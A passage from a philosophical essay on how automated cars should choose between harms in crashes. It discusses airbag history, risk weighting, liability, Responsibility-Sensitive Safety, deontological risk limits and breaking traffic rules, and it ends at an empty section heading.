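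*M* covers only the harm that acting would prevent, which may be much less than the total harm in the accident. According to *Special Crash Investigations*, a history of the airbag by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, driver airbags reduced the risk of death by 31 per cent in purely frontal crashes. Most drivers who would die in such crashes without an airbag would therefore also die with one, and their deaths do not count towards *M*.

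The 17 per cent figure in the street case comes from the same formula. Compared with braking in lane, swerving onto the pavement reduces expected harm by 0.15 if the pavement is empty and increases it by 0.75 if it is not. Swerving is therefore the better choice only if the probability that the pavement is empty is more than 0.75/(0.75 + 0.15), or about 83 per cent, which means the probability that someone is on it must be below about 17 per cent.

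### Frontal airbags in the United States

The formula works only if designers have roughly the right values for *F* and *M*. The designers of early American airbags had the wrong value of *F* for children, and it took years of crash investigations to correct it.

In 1983 only 14 per cent of US drivers wore seat belts, so an airbag had to be able to protect an unbelted adult. According to *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006), the federal standard required cars to pass a 30 mph crash into a rigid barrier with unbelted dummies in the front seats. Cushioning a large, unbelted body takes a lot of gas, and the bag has to fill almost instantly. Some designs inflated so forcefully that they could kill a person within two or three inches of the bag when it fired.

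Researchers had known since the 1970s that an airbag could injure somebody very near it. Infants in rear-facing seats were always that close if their parents put them in the front. Unbelted children slid forward when the driver braked before the crash, and short drivers often sat close to the steering wheel. But Kahane reports that early analyses encouraged optimism about almost every group except infants. Crash data later showed that early airbags increased the overall risk of death for children up to about the age of ten.

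In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring driver and passenger airbags in all new cars from September 1997. NHTSA confirmed the first death caused by an airbag that same year, and the first death of a child in 1993. In November 1996 it acknowledged "a serious dilemma". It estimated that airbags had saved 1,664 lives, but it had identified 31 crashes in which the passenger airbag had killed a child. Only 164 of the people saved were passengers, so the balance was much closer for passengers alone.

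NHTSA then changed the rules three times:

- In March 1997 it let manufacturers replace the unbelted barrier crash with a gentler test on a sled, so that less powerful airbags could pass.
- In November 1997 it let owners with good reason, such as a child who had to ride in front for medical monitoring, have an on-off switch fitted.
- In May 2000 it required "advanced" airbags, phased in from 2003, which stay off or inflate gently when a child is in the seat, or hold back when someone is too close.

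NHTSA expected the first change, to weaker airbags, to prevent 44 per cent of the deaths that airbags caused among children aged 1 to 12, but thought it might increase deaths among unbelted adults by as much as 16 per cent. The results were much better. Kahane compared cars built before and after the change over the same years, 1998 to 2003, and found that deaths of children from airbags in otherwise survivable crashes fell from 353 to 62 per billion vehicle-years, a drop of 83 per cent. The risk of death for drivers and adult passengers did not change significantly. Parents were also moving their children to the back seat during this period, but that does not explain the difference, because Kahane compared both designs over the same years.

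NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) reports that by January 2009 airbags had killed 191 children, 92 adult drivers and 13 adult passengers, and had saved an estimated 28,244 lives, or about 95 for each person killed. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019) estimates that frontal airbags saved 2,790 people aged 13 and over in 2017.

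These totals were good reason to prefer early airbags to no airbags, but a group can be worse off even when the total improves. Of the children who died in frontal crashes while sitting in front of an early airbag, 42 per cent were killed by the airbag in crashes they would otherwise have survived. For adults the figure was about a quarter of one per cent. In the threshold formula, *F* was far higher for an infant than for a belted adult, so a single rule for when and how hard to fire could not suit both. Advanced airbags deal with this by responding to who is in the seat.

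The first step of the procedure had also gone wrong, because the list of options left out a weaker airbag, which manufacturers already had the technology to make. By the early 1990s about 60 per cent of people wore seat belts, so the main reason for such powerful airbags was much less compelling, but the test had not changed.

People also die when a safety system fails to act. *Front Air Bag Nondeployments* cites an NHTSA estimate that 360 of the people who died between 2001 and 2006 in crashes where the front airbags did not fire would have benefited from them. Over the same six years, NHTSA confirmed 75 deaths from airbags that did fire. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since some of the 360 might have died anyway, but they suggest that making airbags much harder to trigger would have been a mistake.

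### Whose risk goes into the sum

A car's path affects everyone nearby, unlike an airbag, which affects only the people in the car. Research software, such as a trajectory planner developed in Munich, already calculates the risks a path creates, and its designers have to decide whose risks to include.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated 683 traffic scenarios to test what difference this makes. Of these, 547 were at T-junctions and the rest were on motorways or where lanes merge. They defined risk as the expected severity of a collision and calculated it separately for the automated car and for each other road user. These risks can differ for the same possible collision, because a cyclist would be hurt much more than the people in the car, and a driver with the automated car in their blind spot cannot predict what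 it will do.

The car drove with one of three settings. The "egoistic" setting minimised only its own risk, the "altruistic" setting minimised only the risk to others, and the "collective" setting minimised the average of the two. In one scenario, the car had to turn left across traffic. With the egoistic setting it turned before another vehicle reached the junction, and with the other two it waited.

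The collective setting reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent compared with the egoistic setting, and increased the car's own risk by about 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. The altruistic setting had the worst overall result. It put the car at considerable risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective setting did, so a policy of always putting other people first can do little extra to protect them.

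The percentages describe scores in a model rather than injuries. The other vehicles in the simulation followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, and Tolksdorf and colleagues set by hand how well the other drivers could predict the car's movements. The scenarios were also ordinary manoeuvres rather than emergencies such as a child running into the road. The study is good evidence that it matters whose risk a car counts, but weak evidence of how much safer anyone would be in real traffic.

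### The motorcyclist with the helmet

Suppose a car cannot avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, who are alike except that only one wears a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises expected harm will hit that rider. This seems unfair, because it makes someone a target for having taken care.

Defenders of the policy can reply, though not very convincingly, that the calculation leaves out the policy's effect on helmet use. If riders learned that wearing a helmet made them targets, some might stop wearing one, which could increase total harm. NHTSA estimates that helmets saved 1,872 lives in 2017. But such dilemmas are so rare that a sensible rider would keep the helmet on for protection in every other kind of crash. Hitting the careful rider would also seem just as unfair if no rider ever found out about the policy.

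A better reply is to stop the car from using the information. Engineers could give both riders the score of an average motorcyclist and program the car to choose on other grounds, such as which collision would be slower. This would cause very few extra deaths because the situation hardly ever arises, but it means accepting a principle of fairness that does not come from minimising harm.

Such information is harder to leave out in ordinary driving. A car travelling between a lorry and a small car can reduce expected harm by keeping further from the lorry, since a collision with the lorry would be worse. Over millions of miles, this would give lorry drivers slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more. Engineers can ignore helmets without raising expected harm much, but ignoring vehicle size would leave out much of what makes a collision dangerous.

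### Doing harm and allowing it

Keeling argues that the car is permitted to brake instead of ramming the skidding motorcyclist, because doing harm is morally different from allowing it. Braking allows the pedestrians to die, whereas accelerating kills someone.

The philosopher Philippa Foot compared the driver of a runaway trolley with a surgeon who can kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people think the driver may steer towards one workman to spare five, but the surgeon must not kill, although the numbers are the same. In Foot's view, the driver is choosing between killing one and killing five, and the duty not to kill five is stronger. The surgeon is choosing between killing one and letting five die, and the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to help.

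These cases count against minimising harm only if "harm" means just how badly people get hurt. As Keeling notes, a designer can instead give killing a worse score than letting die. For example, if killing counted five times as much as letting die, the car would ram the motorcyclist only if doing so would save more than five people.

This reply works for people who think killing is worse than letting die but that large enough numbers can justify it. It does not satisfy anyone who thinks ramming the motorcyclist is wrong however big the crowd. The designer cannot satisfy them by making the penalty infinite, because almost every manoeuvre has some tiny chance of killing someone, so almost all the totals would be infinite.

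The distinction matters less in the street case. The automated car is the danger, and it will do the harm whether it hits the pedestrian, the cyclist or the person on the pavement. It is therefore more like Foot's trolley than like the surgeon or the skidding motorcycle, which supports comparing the harms. But Foot's six workmen are equally innocent, whereas the pedestrian stepped into the road.

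### Responsibility for creating the danger

Kauppinen argues that responsibility for the danger can matter more than the total harm. In his main example, three friends racing each other jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man is walking. Steering would put one life at risk instead of three, but Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong because the friends' recklessness created the danger and the pedestrian did nothing to cause it.

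In a second example, the three people in the road are marathon runners. Misleading signs have sent them off the route, and they reasonably believe the road is closed to traffic. Like the friends, they have caused the danger, but they could not have known they were doing so. Here Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards the one person on the pavement.

Kauppinen concludes that people are *liable* to harm, meaning that they lose their right not to suffer it, if they voluntarily did something they could have known might create such a danger and could have avoided without unreasonable sacrifice. A liable person does not deserve to be hurt and may not be to blame. But if somebody has to bear the risk, he thinks it should normally be the liable person.

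A designer could build this into the street case by giving less weight to harm suffered by the pedestrian. If that harm counted for less than about 42 per cent of its full value, and the other scores stayed the same, braking in lane would have the lowest total.

However, the car cannot determine whether the pedestrian is liable. The person in the road might be a careless adult, a child, or someone fleeing an attacker. Kauppinen accepts that no car will be able to make such judgements in the near future. He suggests that people might take over driving where collisions with pedestrians are likely, even if this leads to more accidents overall, because people are fairly good at recognising recklessness.

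Human moral insight would not help in a split-second emergency. Ricky realises what is going on before she has to choose, but a real driver in the street case would hit the pedestrian before having time to judge anything. Relying on the driver's insight instead of the car's quick braking would therefore be worse.

Kauppinen's argument is stronger when it concerns the car's own user, because nobody has to guess what a stranger was thinking. He imagines that Jerry's well-maintained automated car goes out of control through no fault of Jerry's. It can hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Kauppinen thinks the programmer, who has no special duty to either of them, should direct more of the risk towards Jerry, because he chose to put a heavy machine on the road and Janey took no comparable risk. Since Jerry took every precaution, his liability is low,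 and the car might reflect this by choosing at random, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of endangering Jerry and a one-in-five chance of endangering Janey.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, whom Kauppinen quotes, object that a user whose car crashes has done nothing different from any other user and is just unlucky. Kauppinen replies that the user, though not to blame, still took a foreseeable risk, and that it is fairer for the user to bear the consequences than for a stranger to. This is reasonable for an adult going out to lunch, but much less so for a child in the back seat, who did not choose the journey.

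### Whether self-interested people would agree to it

People might have selfish reasons to accept a policy of minimising harm. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* compares three arrangements, two of which come from Gogoll and Müller. Under a *personal* ethics setting, each user decides how the car should treat its passengers and other people in an emergency. Under a *mandatory* setting, every car follows the same policy. The third arrangement is to have no ethics settings.

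Gogoll and Müller argue that self-interested people should want a mandatory setting that minimises harm, even though it might sacrifice them, because personal settings would probably lead to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if they all act selfishly than if none of them do. The invented figures below, in deaths per million people per year, show how this could happen.

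| Your car's setting | Your risk if all other cars minimise total harm | Your risk if all other cars protect their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise total harm | 10 | 13 |
| Protect its own passengers | 9 | 12 |

Whatever other people choose, you reduce your own risk by 1 if your car protects its passengers. But if everyone reasons like this, everyone's risk is 12, and a mandatory setting would reduce it to 10. The on-off switch for airbags did not create this problem, because switching off an airbag affects only people in the same car.

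*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* uses both duty-based and utilitarian arguments to reject personal and mandatory ethics settings, and argues that cars should have no ethics setting at all. But a car without an ethics setting still has a policy, and if every car of the same model follows it, its users in effect have a mandatory setting.

The dilemma may also be milder than it looks in the table. In a representative German survey by Krügel and a co-author, participants were willing to take some risk to benefit other road users. Such people might choose the harm-minimising setting voluntarily, although agreeing to a small risk in a survey is easier than buying a car that imposes one.

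A more serious problem is that the figures in the table are the same for everybody. Most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, so they benefit when other people's cars take their safety into account. Someone who always travels in a heavy car and rarely walks would gain less from this, and might be better off if every car protected its own passengers. A motorcyclist who always wears a helmet would have a selfish reason to reject any version of the policy that depended on helmet use.

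## Fixed rules and prohibitions

In the street case, the car minimises expected harm by steering onto the pavement (option C), because the chance of anyone being there is only 5 per cent. A designer who distrusts that figure may prefer a fixed rule, which sets the action for a type of situation without weighing outcomes case by case. The obvious choice is "brake and stay in lane" (option A). On the example's numbers, this rule raises expected harm from 0.075 to 0.18, so its supporters have to justify the extra 0.105.

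Other people would keep the car off the pavement even if the figures were right. They want a prohibition, a fixed rule that forbids a type of act even when the act would reduce total harm. Defending such a rule doesn't require showing that it reduces harm, but its supporters must decide what it forbids when nobody knows whether the act will hurt anyone.

### Speed, predictability and scrutiny

A driver with one second to react can follow a rule but cannot add up probabilities. Tenenbaum (2017) points out in *Action, Deontology, and Risk* that standard decision theory requires more precise calculation than anyone could be expected to do, especially when time is very short.

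A car's computer can do the calculations almost instantly, but it may need time to detect who is nearby. A car that always brakes in lane doesn't have to check who is on the pavement. If the car in the street case spent an extra tenth of a second checking before it braked, it would hit the pedestrian at about 27 km/h instead of 21. However, all three options begin with braking, so a well-designed car would brake at once and check while it slowed down. The rule saves time only if a swerve has to start immediately to work.

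Predictability is a better argument for fixed rules. A pedestrian who sees the car coming may jump back onto the pavement, which is sensible if the car stays in its lane, but they may be hit if it swerves. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Goodall in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times more likely than human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall suspected that this was partly because of the way they stopped at junctions. A car can surprise people even when it follows a rule, so a rule makes it predictable only if the people nearby know the rule or would expect a human driver to behave the same way.

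Rules are also easier for the public to judge. Anyone can understand "brake and stay in lane" and object to it, but someone who objects to a choice calculated from scores has to work out which probability or harm score is wrong. Publishing the scores would help experts more than ordinary pedestrians.

### Rule consequentialism

Rule-consequentialists, who judge acts by the results of general adherence to a rule, defend rules more systematically. In the best-known modern version, Brad Hooker compares codes of rules by what would happen if nearly everyone in each new generation learned to accept them, counting the burdens of teaching them. The best code has the highest expected value, with some priority for the worst-off people. An act is wrong if that code forbids it.

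A fixed rule suits a manufacturer, whose decision covers thousands of emergencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* suggests that the long-term effects of applying a procedure universally or repeatedly may sometimes be easier to predict than the effects of applying it once.

Critics object that it makes no sense to follow a rule for the sake of good results when breaking it would clearly produce better ones. If the rule-consequentialist adds an exception each time this happens, the rules turn into case-by-case calculation. Hooker can reply that a code full of exceptions is hard to teach, that people misapply exceptions, and that nobody can rely on a person who is always looking for one. His code also includes a general rule to prevent disasters, so it doesn't require people to follow the other rules when doing so would lead to disaster.

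The first part of this reply hardly applies to software, which can be copied for free. The other two parts still apply, because a car may mistake a busy pavement for an empty one, and people need to know what it will do. Rule consequentialism supports a rule of braking in lane if such mistakes and surprises would add more than 0.105 to the expected harm of swerving. Otherwise, it supports a rule that allows the swerve.

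### When simple rules beat calculation

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has shown that simple rules can be more accurate than complex calculations, as well as quicker. In the 1990s, his research group tested a rule called "take the best" against multiple regression on 20 real data sets. The task was to predict which of two things scored higher on some measure, such as which of two schools had the higher drop-out rate. "Take the best" checked the clues in order of reliability and relied only on the first one that distinguished the two, while regression weighted and added all the clues. Regression did slightly better on the data used to set the weights, with 77 per cent correct against 75, but worse on new data, with 68 per cent against 71.

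A simple rule can predict better than a flexible method because the flexible method fits chance features of its data as well as the real pattern, and the chance features don't recur. The simple rule tends to do better when data are scarce compared with the number of clues, when the environment is noisy or changing, and when one clue matters far more than the rest or the clues largely repeat each other. With plenty of data from a stable environment, the flexible method usually does better. Choosing the right simple rule is also difficult without feedback on how well it works.

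A car has much better data on its own brakes than on who is standing behind a parked van. Suppose it always assumes a 5 per cent chance of a person on the pavement, but on busy streets the true chance is 30 per cent. Swerving there is better than braking by 0.105 on quiet streets and worse by 0.12 on busy ones. Always braking therefore does better overall than always swerving only if more than about 47 per cent of these emergencies happen on busy streets. That is possible, since pedestrians mostly step out where there are many of them. But a car that could tell busy streets from quiet ones, even roughly, would do better than under either rule.

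### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The most fully developed set of fixed rules for automated cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driving technology, so they had a commercial interest in a standard that cars could meet. They wanted a precise version of the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They start from five rules:

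1. Stay far enough back that you never run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when you move into their lane.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if others fail to yield.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent a collision whenever you can do so without causing a different one.

For the first rule, they calculate how far a car must stay behind the one in front. They imagine the worst case they consider reasonable. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes some time to respond, and may even be accelerating during that time, and then it brakes until it stops. The safe distance is the smallest gap that still prevents a collision:

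*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*₂² / 2*B*

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the rear car's response time, and *a* is its greatest acceleration during that time. *b* is the weakest braking the rear car will then apply, and *B* is the hardest braking to expect from the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, so the ones below are only for illustration. Both cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.89 metres per second), and the response time is 0.3 seconds, as in the street case. *a* is 2, *b* is 6 and *B* is 8 metres per second squared.

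| Term | What it measures | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| *v*₁*ρ* | Distance the rear car covers at its original speed before it responds | 4.17 |
| ½*aρ*² | Extra distance if it is accelerating | 0.09 |
| (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² / 2*b* | Its braking distance from the higher speed | 17.49 |
| −*v*₂² / 2*B* | Minus the front car's braking distance | −12.06 |
| *d* | Safe distance | 9.7 |

With a response time of 1.5 seconds, which is typical of a surprised human driver, the safe distance would be about 35 metres.

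The rule also specifies what the rear car must do when the gap becomes too small, for example because another car changes lanes. After its response time, the rear car must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. The car starts at a safe distance, and when the distance becomes unsafe, it still has just enough room to brake, so it either recovers a safe distance or stops without a collision. The same argument applies each time the distance becomes unsafe again.

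The proof works partly because the car can consider every other vehicle separately and then apply the lowest acceleration that any of them requires. If a rule also required cars to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, a car with a braking vehicle in front of it would have to speed up and slow down at the same time.

Other researchers used the theorem-proving software KeYmaera X to formally prove that the rule prevents collisions between cars travelling in the same direction along a road (*Slow Down, Move Over*, 2023). They then turned the model into working code in a way that preserves the proof, which few driving policies allow.

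The proof depends on its assumptions, though. If the front car braked at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, a rear car that had left exactly 9.7 metres could hit it at about 19 km/h. On ice, the rear car might also fail to brake at 6 metres per second squared. RSS covers only decisions. It assumes that the car has correctly detected what is around it, and its designers treat detection as a separate problem. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites later work on uncertain perception, safe swerves and fitting the model's values to recorded driving.

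The formula is exact, but people have to choose its values, and that choice is partly moral. A higher *B* protects against harder braking but lengthens every gap. If the car assumed that the vehicle in front could stop instantly, the safe distance in the example would rise from 9.7 metres to nearly 22, and on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into the gap. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively, and points out that the line between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

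This is also where RSS has most influenced standards. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from an international engineering association, lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model for automated driving must include, such as how hard they might brake. It doesn't require RSS itself or set values for the assumptions.

RSS is designed to ensure that a car never causes an accident, but a car surrounded by other vehicles still cannot stop one of them from hitting it. In the street case, the distance formula does not help because nobody was in front of the car until the pedestrian stepped out. The fourth rule might have made the car slow down beforehand. Once the pedestrian is in the road, the fifth rule requires the car to avoid the collision if it can do so without causing another, but the car cannot determine whether swerving would cause one.

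### Rule 9 and uninvolved people

The same difficulty arises for Rule 9 of the Ethics Commission. It says that a car must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and that the people involved in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

A car can obey the first prohibition without knowing what will happen, by ignoring the forbidden information. But this can increase expected harm, because a frail person is more likely than a strong one to die in the same collision, and Rule 9 requires the car to score both as an average person.

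The second prohibition is harder to apply. The Commission cites a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on a law that would have let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this treats them as mere instruments. By the same reasoning, the Commission says it is always wrong for an automated vehicle to kill or seriously injure someone. But it also says that a manufacturer who has done everything one could reasonably expect is not liable for such a death, just as with an airbag that kills someone by inflating improperly, so it cannot mean to forbid every design that might hurt somebody.

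The Commission allows programming that reduces the number of injuries, as long as it lowers the risk for every road user equally, but option C doesn't pass this test. Compared with braking, it reduces harm to the person in the road by 0.15 but increases harm to a person on the pavement by 0.90. Somebody therefore gains from the policy only if they are more than six times as likely to step out in front of a car as to be on the pavement when someone else does. The average person is 20 times as likely, because each emergency involves one pedestrian in the road and a 5 per cent chance of one on the pavement. But somebody who is careful never to step out gains nothing and bears some of the risk.

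Rule 9 therefore seems to favour braking in lane. But "sacrifice" is an odd word for swerving onto a pavement that is probably empty, and someone who reads the rule less strictly could allow the swerve if the risk were small enough.

### A limit on the risk

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes three ways that someone who believes in an absolute prohibition can treat risk. The first is to forbid any act that has any chance of breaking the prohibition. If the prohibition is against killing innocent people, this would forbid nearly everything, including driving a friend to the airport. The second is to forbid only acts that are certain to break the prohibition, which would forbid almost nothing. The third is to forbid acts whose risk of breaking it is above a set limit.

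The table shows two limits applied to the street case. Additional harm to the hidden person here means the probability that a swerve seriously injures them if they are there. That probability is 60 per cent for a cyclist and 90 per cent for a person on the pavement.

| Option | Risk of serious harm to an uninvolved person | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0 | Allowed | Allowed |
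| B: swerve into the oncoming lane | 0.15 × 0.60 = 9% | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| C: swerve onto the pavement | 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% | Allowed | Forbidden |

With a 5 per cent limit, the car may still choose the option with the least expected harm, but with a 1 per cent limit it may only brake. The limit therefore determines what the car may do, and it is hard to justify one figure over another. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney (2018) asks how there could be nothing wrong with an act that has a 27 per cent chance of breaking a promise if a 28 per cent chance makes it strictly forbidden.

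A limit also loses a main advantage of a fixed rule, because the car needs an accurate estimate to apply it. If the chance of a person on the pavement were 6 per cent instead of 5, the risk would be 5.4 per cent and the swerve would break the 5 per cent limit. Engineers would find it hard to tell a 5 per cent chance from a 6 per cent chance.

Tarsney derives the limit from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Suppose that keeping a promise matters more than any pleasure, and you may have promised to help a friend on the day of a big game. If the chance that you promised is at least 50 per cent, helping is at least as likely as going to the game to reach any given level of value, so you ought to help. Below 50 per cent, this argument no longer rules out the game. A limit of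 50 per cent would permit all three options in the street case. Tarsney accepts that this limit seems far too lax for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person, and presents it as a minimum to which people could add stricter principles.

### The two skiers

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) presents a well-known argument against limits. (Michael Smith is not the Smith who discusses Jill and Harry.) In its example, two skiers are heading down a mountain by different routes. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot the skier first. You believe you ought to kill someone who is deliberately trying to murder others, but that killing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden. You don't know whether either skier realises what is about to happen.

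Suppose you may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is no more than 5 per cent, and each of two skiers has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. You may shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8 per cent, so you may not shoot both. It seems absurd that two acts should be permissible separately but forbidden together when neither affects the other.

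If you judged each shot separately and ignored the total risk, the limit would allow you to shoot at two skiers with two bullets but forbid you to hit both with one, because that single shot would carry a 7.8 per cent risk. The same problem could arise for a car if one swerve took it past two doorways, with a 4 per cent chance at each of seriously injuring someone coming out.

The problem is worse for a manufacturer, whose software will make the same choice repeatedly. If each swerve has a 4.5 per cent risk of seriously injuring an uninvolved person, the risk of at least one such injury is 8.8 per cent after two swerves and about 99 per cent after 100. A limit on the policy's total risk would therefore forbid the swerve, however low the designers set the limit for each one. Huemer makes the same point about criminal trials. Even if courts demand very strong evidence, they will almost certainly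 convict an innocent person in millions of trials, but few people conclude that there should be no courts.

### Three replies

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that the limit should apply to each person who might be wronged, not to the total. Each skier can object to a high risk of dying while innocent, but not on the grounds that someone else also faces a risk. Since each skier's risk is only 4 per cent, you may shoot both, with one bullet or two. This also explains why courts can be acceptable even though they sometimes convict innocent people.

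Applying the risk limit to each person separately is natural for anyone who bases prohibitions on individual rights, but several small risks to the same person can still add up to more than the limit. Huemer also objects that this approach can favour endangering a crowd. In a version of his example adapted to a 5 per cent limit, a manoeuvre with a 5.1 per cent chance of killing one particular person would be forbidden, while one that was certain to kill somebody in a group of 25, each with an equal 4 per cent chance of dying, might be allowed.

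Another problem is that a limit on the risk to each person protects people the car has identified much better than people it cannot see. In the street case, nobody knows who might be on the pavement. If any one of 50 local residents is equally likely to be there, a swerve gives each of them only a 0.09 per cent risk of serious injury. Even a 1 per cent limit would allow that swerve, and the same reasoning could allow the riskier one into the oncoming lane. Yet if somebody is on the pavement, the swerve gives that person a 90 per cent chance of serious injury.

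Tenenbaum rejects multiplying the probability of a wrong by its seriousness. Multiplication makes sense for someone trying to produce as much of some value as possible, but deontologists, who think some acts are wrong for reasons other than their results, don't have that aim. They think killing, seriously endangering someone, and imposing a trivial risk are different kinds of act, with different rules. For example, when defending yourself against an attacker, you may impose a trivial risk on a bystander, but you may not seriously endanger them.

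Tenenbaum illustrates this with a truck driver taking food to a famine. The quickest route crosses farmland where children often play, and the driver would not see them from the cab, so driving across is wrong. During the harvest season, a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away, and the driver ought to cross even though someone might have broken the rule. Tenenbaum accepts that probability matters, but denies that a very small change in it can by itself make a wrong act permissible. If it is wrong to shoot at an attacker because the bullet will very likely hit a bystander, aiming a millimetre further from the bystander doesn't make the shot permissible.

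This describes ordinary moral thinking better than a formula does. It also suggests an objection to option C. People are entitled to be on a pavement, and driving onto one without being able to see who is there seems to endanger them seriously, even if the risk is 4.5 per cent. But the line between serious and trivial risks is vague. A person can use judgement in unclear cases, whereas an engineer has to set the line in the software, which again means choosing a number.

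Seth Lazar, by contrast, rejects a limit modelled on the "beyond reasonable doubt" standard of criminal law (*In dubious battle*) and argues that the basic ideas of decision theory should not put deontologists off (*Duty and Doubt*). The simplest way to apply this to the street case is to give extra weight to harm to an uninvolved person. If the weight is *w*, swerving onto the pavement scores 0.03 + 0.045*w*, and braking in lane still scores 0.18. Braking is better once *w* is more than about 3.3. A designer who thinks injuring an uninvolved person is four times as bad as injuring the pedestrian equally badly should therefore program the car to brake.

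With a fixed weight, two swerves that are each worth the risk are also worth it together, so the skier problem doesn't arise. But a fixed weight is not an absolute prohibition, because enough benefit can always outweigh it. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, argue that expected utility theory can accommodate absolute priorities too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the value of saving lives levels off and never exceeds 100, however many people are saved, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. It is then never right to do something that is certain to kill an innocent person, but it can be right to take a risk of up to 10 per cent of killing one in order to save enough people. The drawback is that once the total is near 100, saving more people adds almost no value.

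In *Risky Killing*, Lazar argues that killing an innocent person is worse if the killer took a greater risk of doing so, because this shows more disrespect and makes people less secure. On this view, killing the cyclist after taking a 9 per cent risk would be worse than killing the person on the pavement after taking a 4.5 per cent risk. Standard expected utility theory cannot easily account for this, because it gives an outcome the same value however likely it was. In *Anton's Game*, Lazar (2016) finds further problems when someone makes the same risky choice repeatedly, as a fleet of cars would.

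Tarsney thinks that using such weights gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. That is a fair complaint if the aim is to explain why killing is wrong, but Lazar's approach is still the most useful of the three for a designer. It gives an answer in every case, and a small error in the weight matters little when the options are nearly tied. Smith and Jackson show that a 5 per cent limit cannot mark the exact point at which an act becomes absolutely wrong, but regulators could still have reason to set one. A speed limit is also arbitrary, and it is useful because people can check whether a driver has kept to it.

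### Breaking traffic rules to prevent harm

A car that swerves onto the pavement also breaks the law in many countries. Reed and colleagues argue that automated cars should sometimes break traffic rules to make the roads safer. Human drivers already have some discretion. In the UK it is an offence to drive on a footpath, but a court must not convict a driver who proves they did it to save life, put out a fire or deal with a similar emergency. Police also overlook many minor offences, or never see them. An automated car records its speed and position continuously, so the authorities can find every breach. Its makers therefore need to know in advance which breaches are acceptable.

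Reed and colleagues examined responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which asked whether automated cars should ever exceed the speed limit or mount the kerb. Some respondents would never allow speeding and worried that any tolerance would become the new limit. Others would allow it briefly, for example to finish overtaking before an oncoming vehicle arrived. Most would let a car mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, but a minority would never allow it. Many objected to mounting the kerb at speed because the car could burst a tyre, lose control or hit a lamp post.

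These dangers matter in the street case because the harm scores don't include them. Option C's expected harm is only 0.035 lower than option B's, so a modest chance of losing control at the kerb would make B the option with the least expected harm. It would take an additional 0.105 to make braking better than C. Proposals to let cars mount the kerb generally assume they will do so at about parking speed, much slower than any useful swerve in the street case.

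Reed and colleagues think that nobody could list every exception the rule needs, because driving conditions vary too much. They don't expect a system trained on examples to learn the missing exceptions either, since collisions are rare and examples don't show why an exception is justified. They propose that legislators, after consulting the public, define an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores a car's possible actions by what society values. The car would pick the action with the best score, and legislators would revise the formula as they learned from experience.

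This would make the policy more democratic, but it would largely replace fixed rules with the kind of weighing those rules were meant to avoid. Reed and colleagues also consider using the formula only in exceptional situations and ordinary traffic rules otherwise. They recognize that this brings back the original problem, because someone would have to define the exceptional situations in advance.

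UK law avoids this problem for human drivers by leaving the exception vague and letting a court decide afterwards whether there was an emergency. For a self-driving car to use an exception for saving life, its designers have to specify in advance how likely the collision must be, how fast the car may cross the kerb, and how likely it must be that the pavement is empty.

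## Precaution: safety margins, worst cases and stopping

Expected harm, risk limits and weighted prohibitions all depend on an estimate of who might be in the way. A designer who doesn't trust the estimate may prefer a precautionary policy. But people use "precaution" for at least three policies: choosing between dangerous options by their worst outcomes, slowing down so that emergencies rarely arise, and stopping when the car cannot continue normally. A designer can accept any one of these and reject the others.

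### Choosing by the worst case

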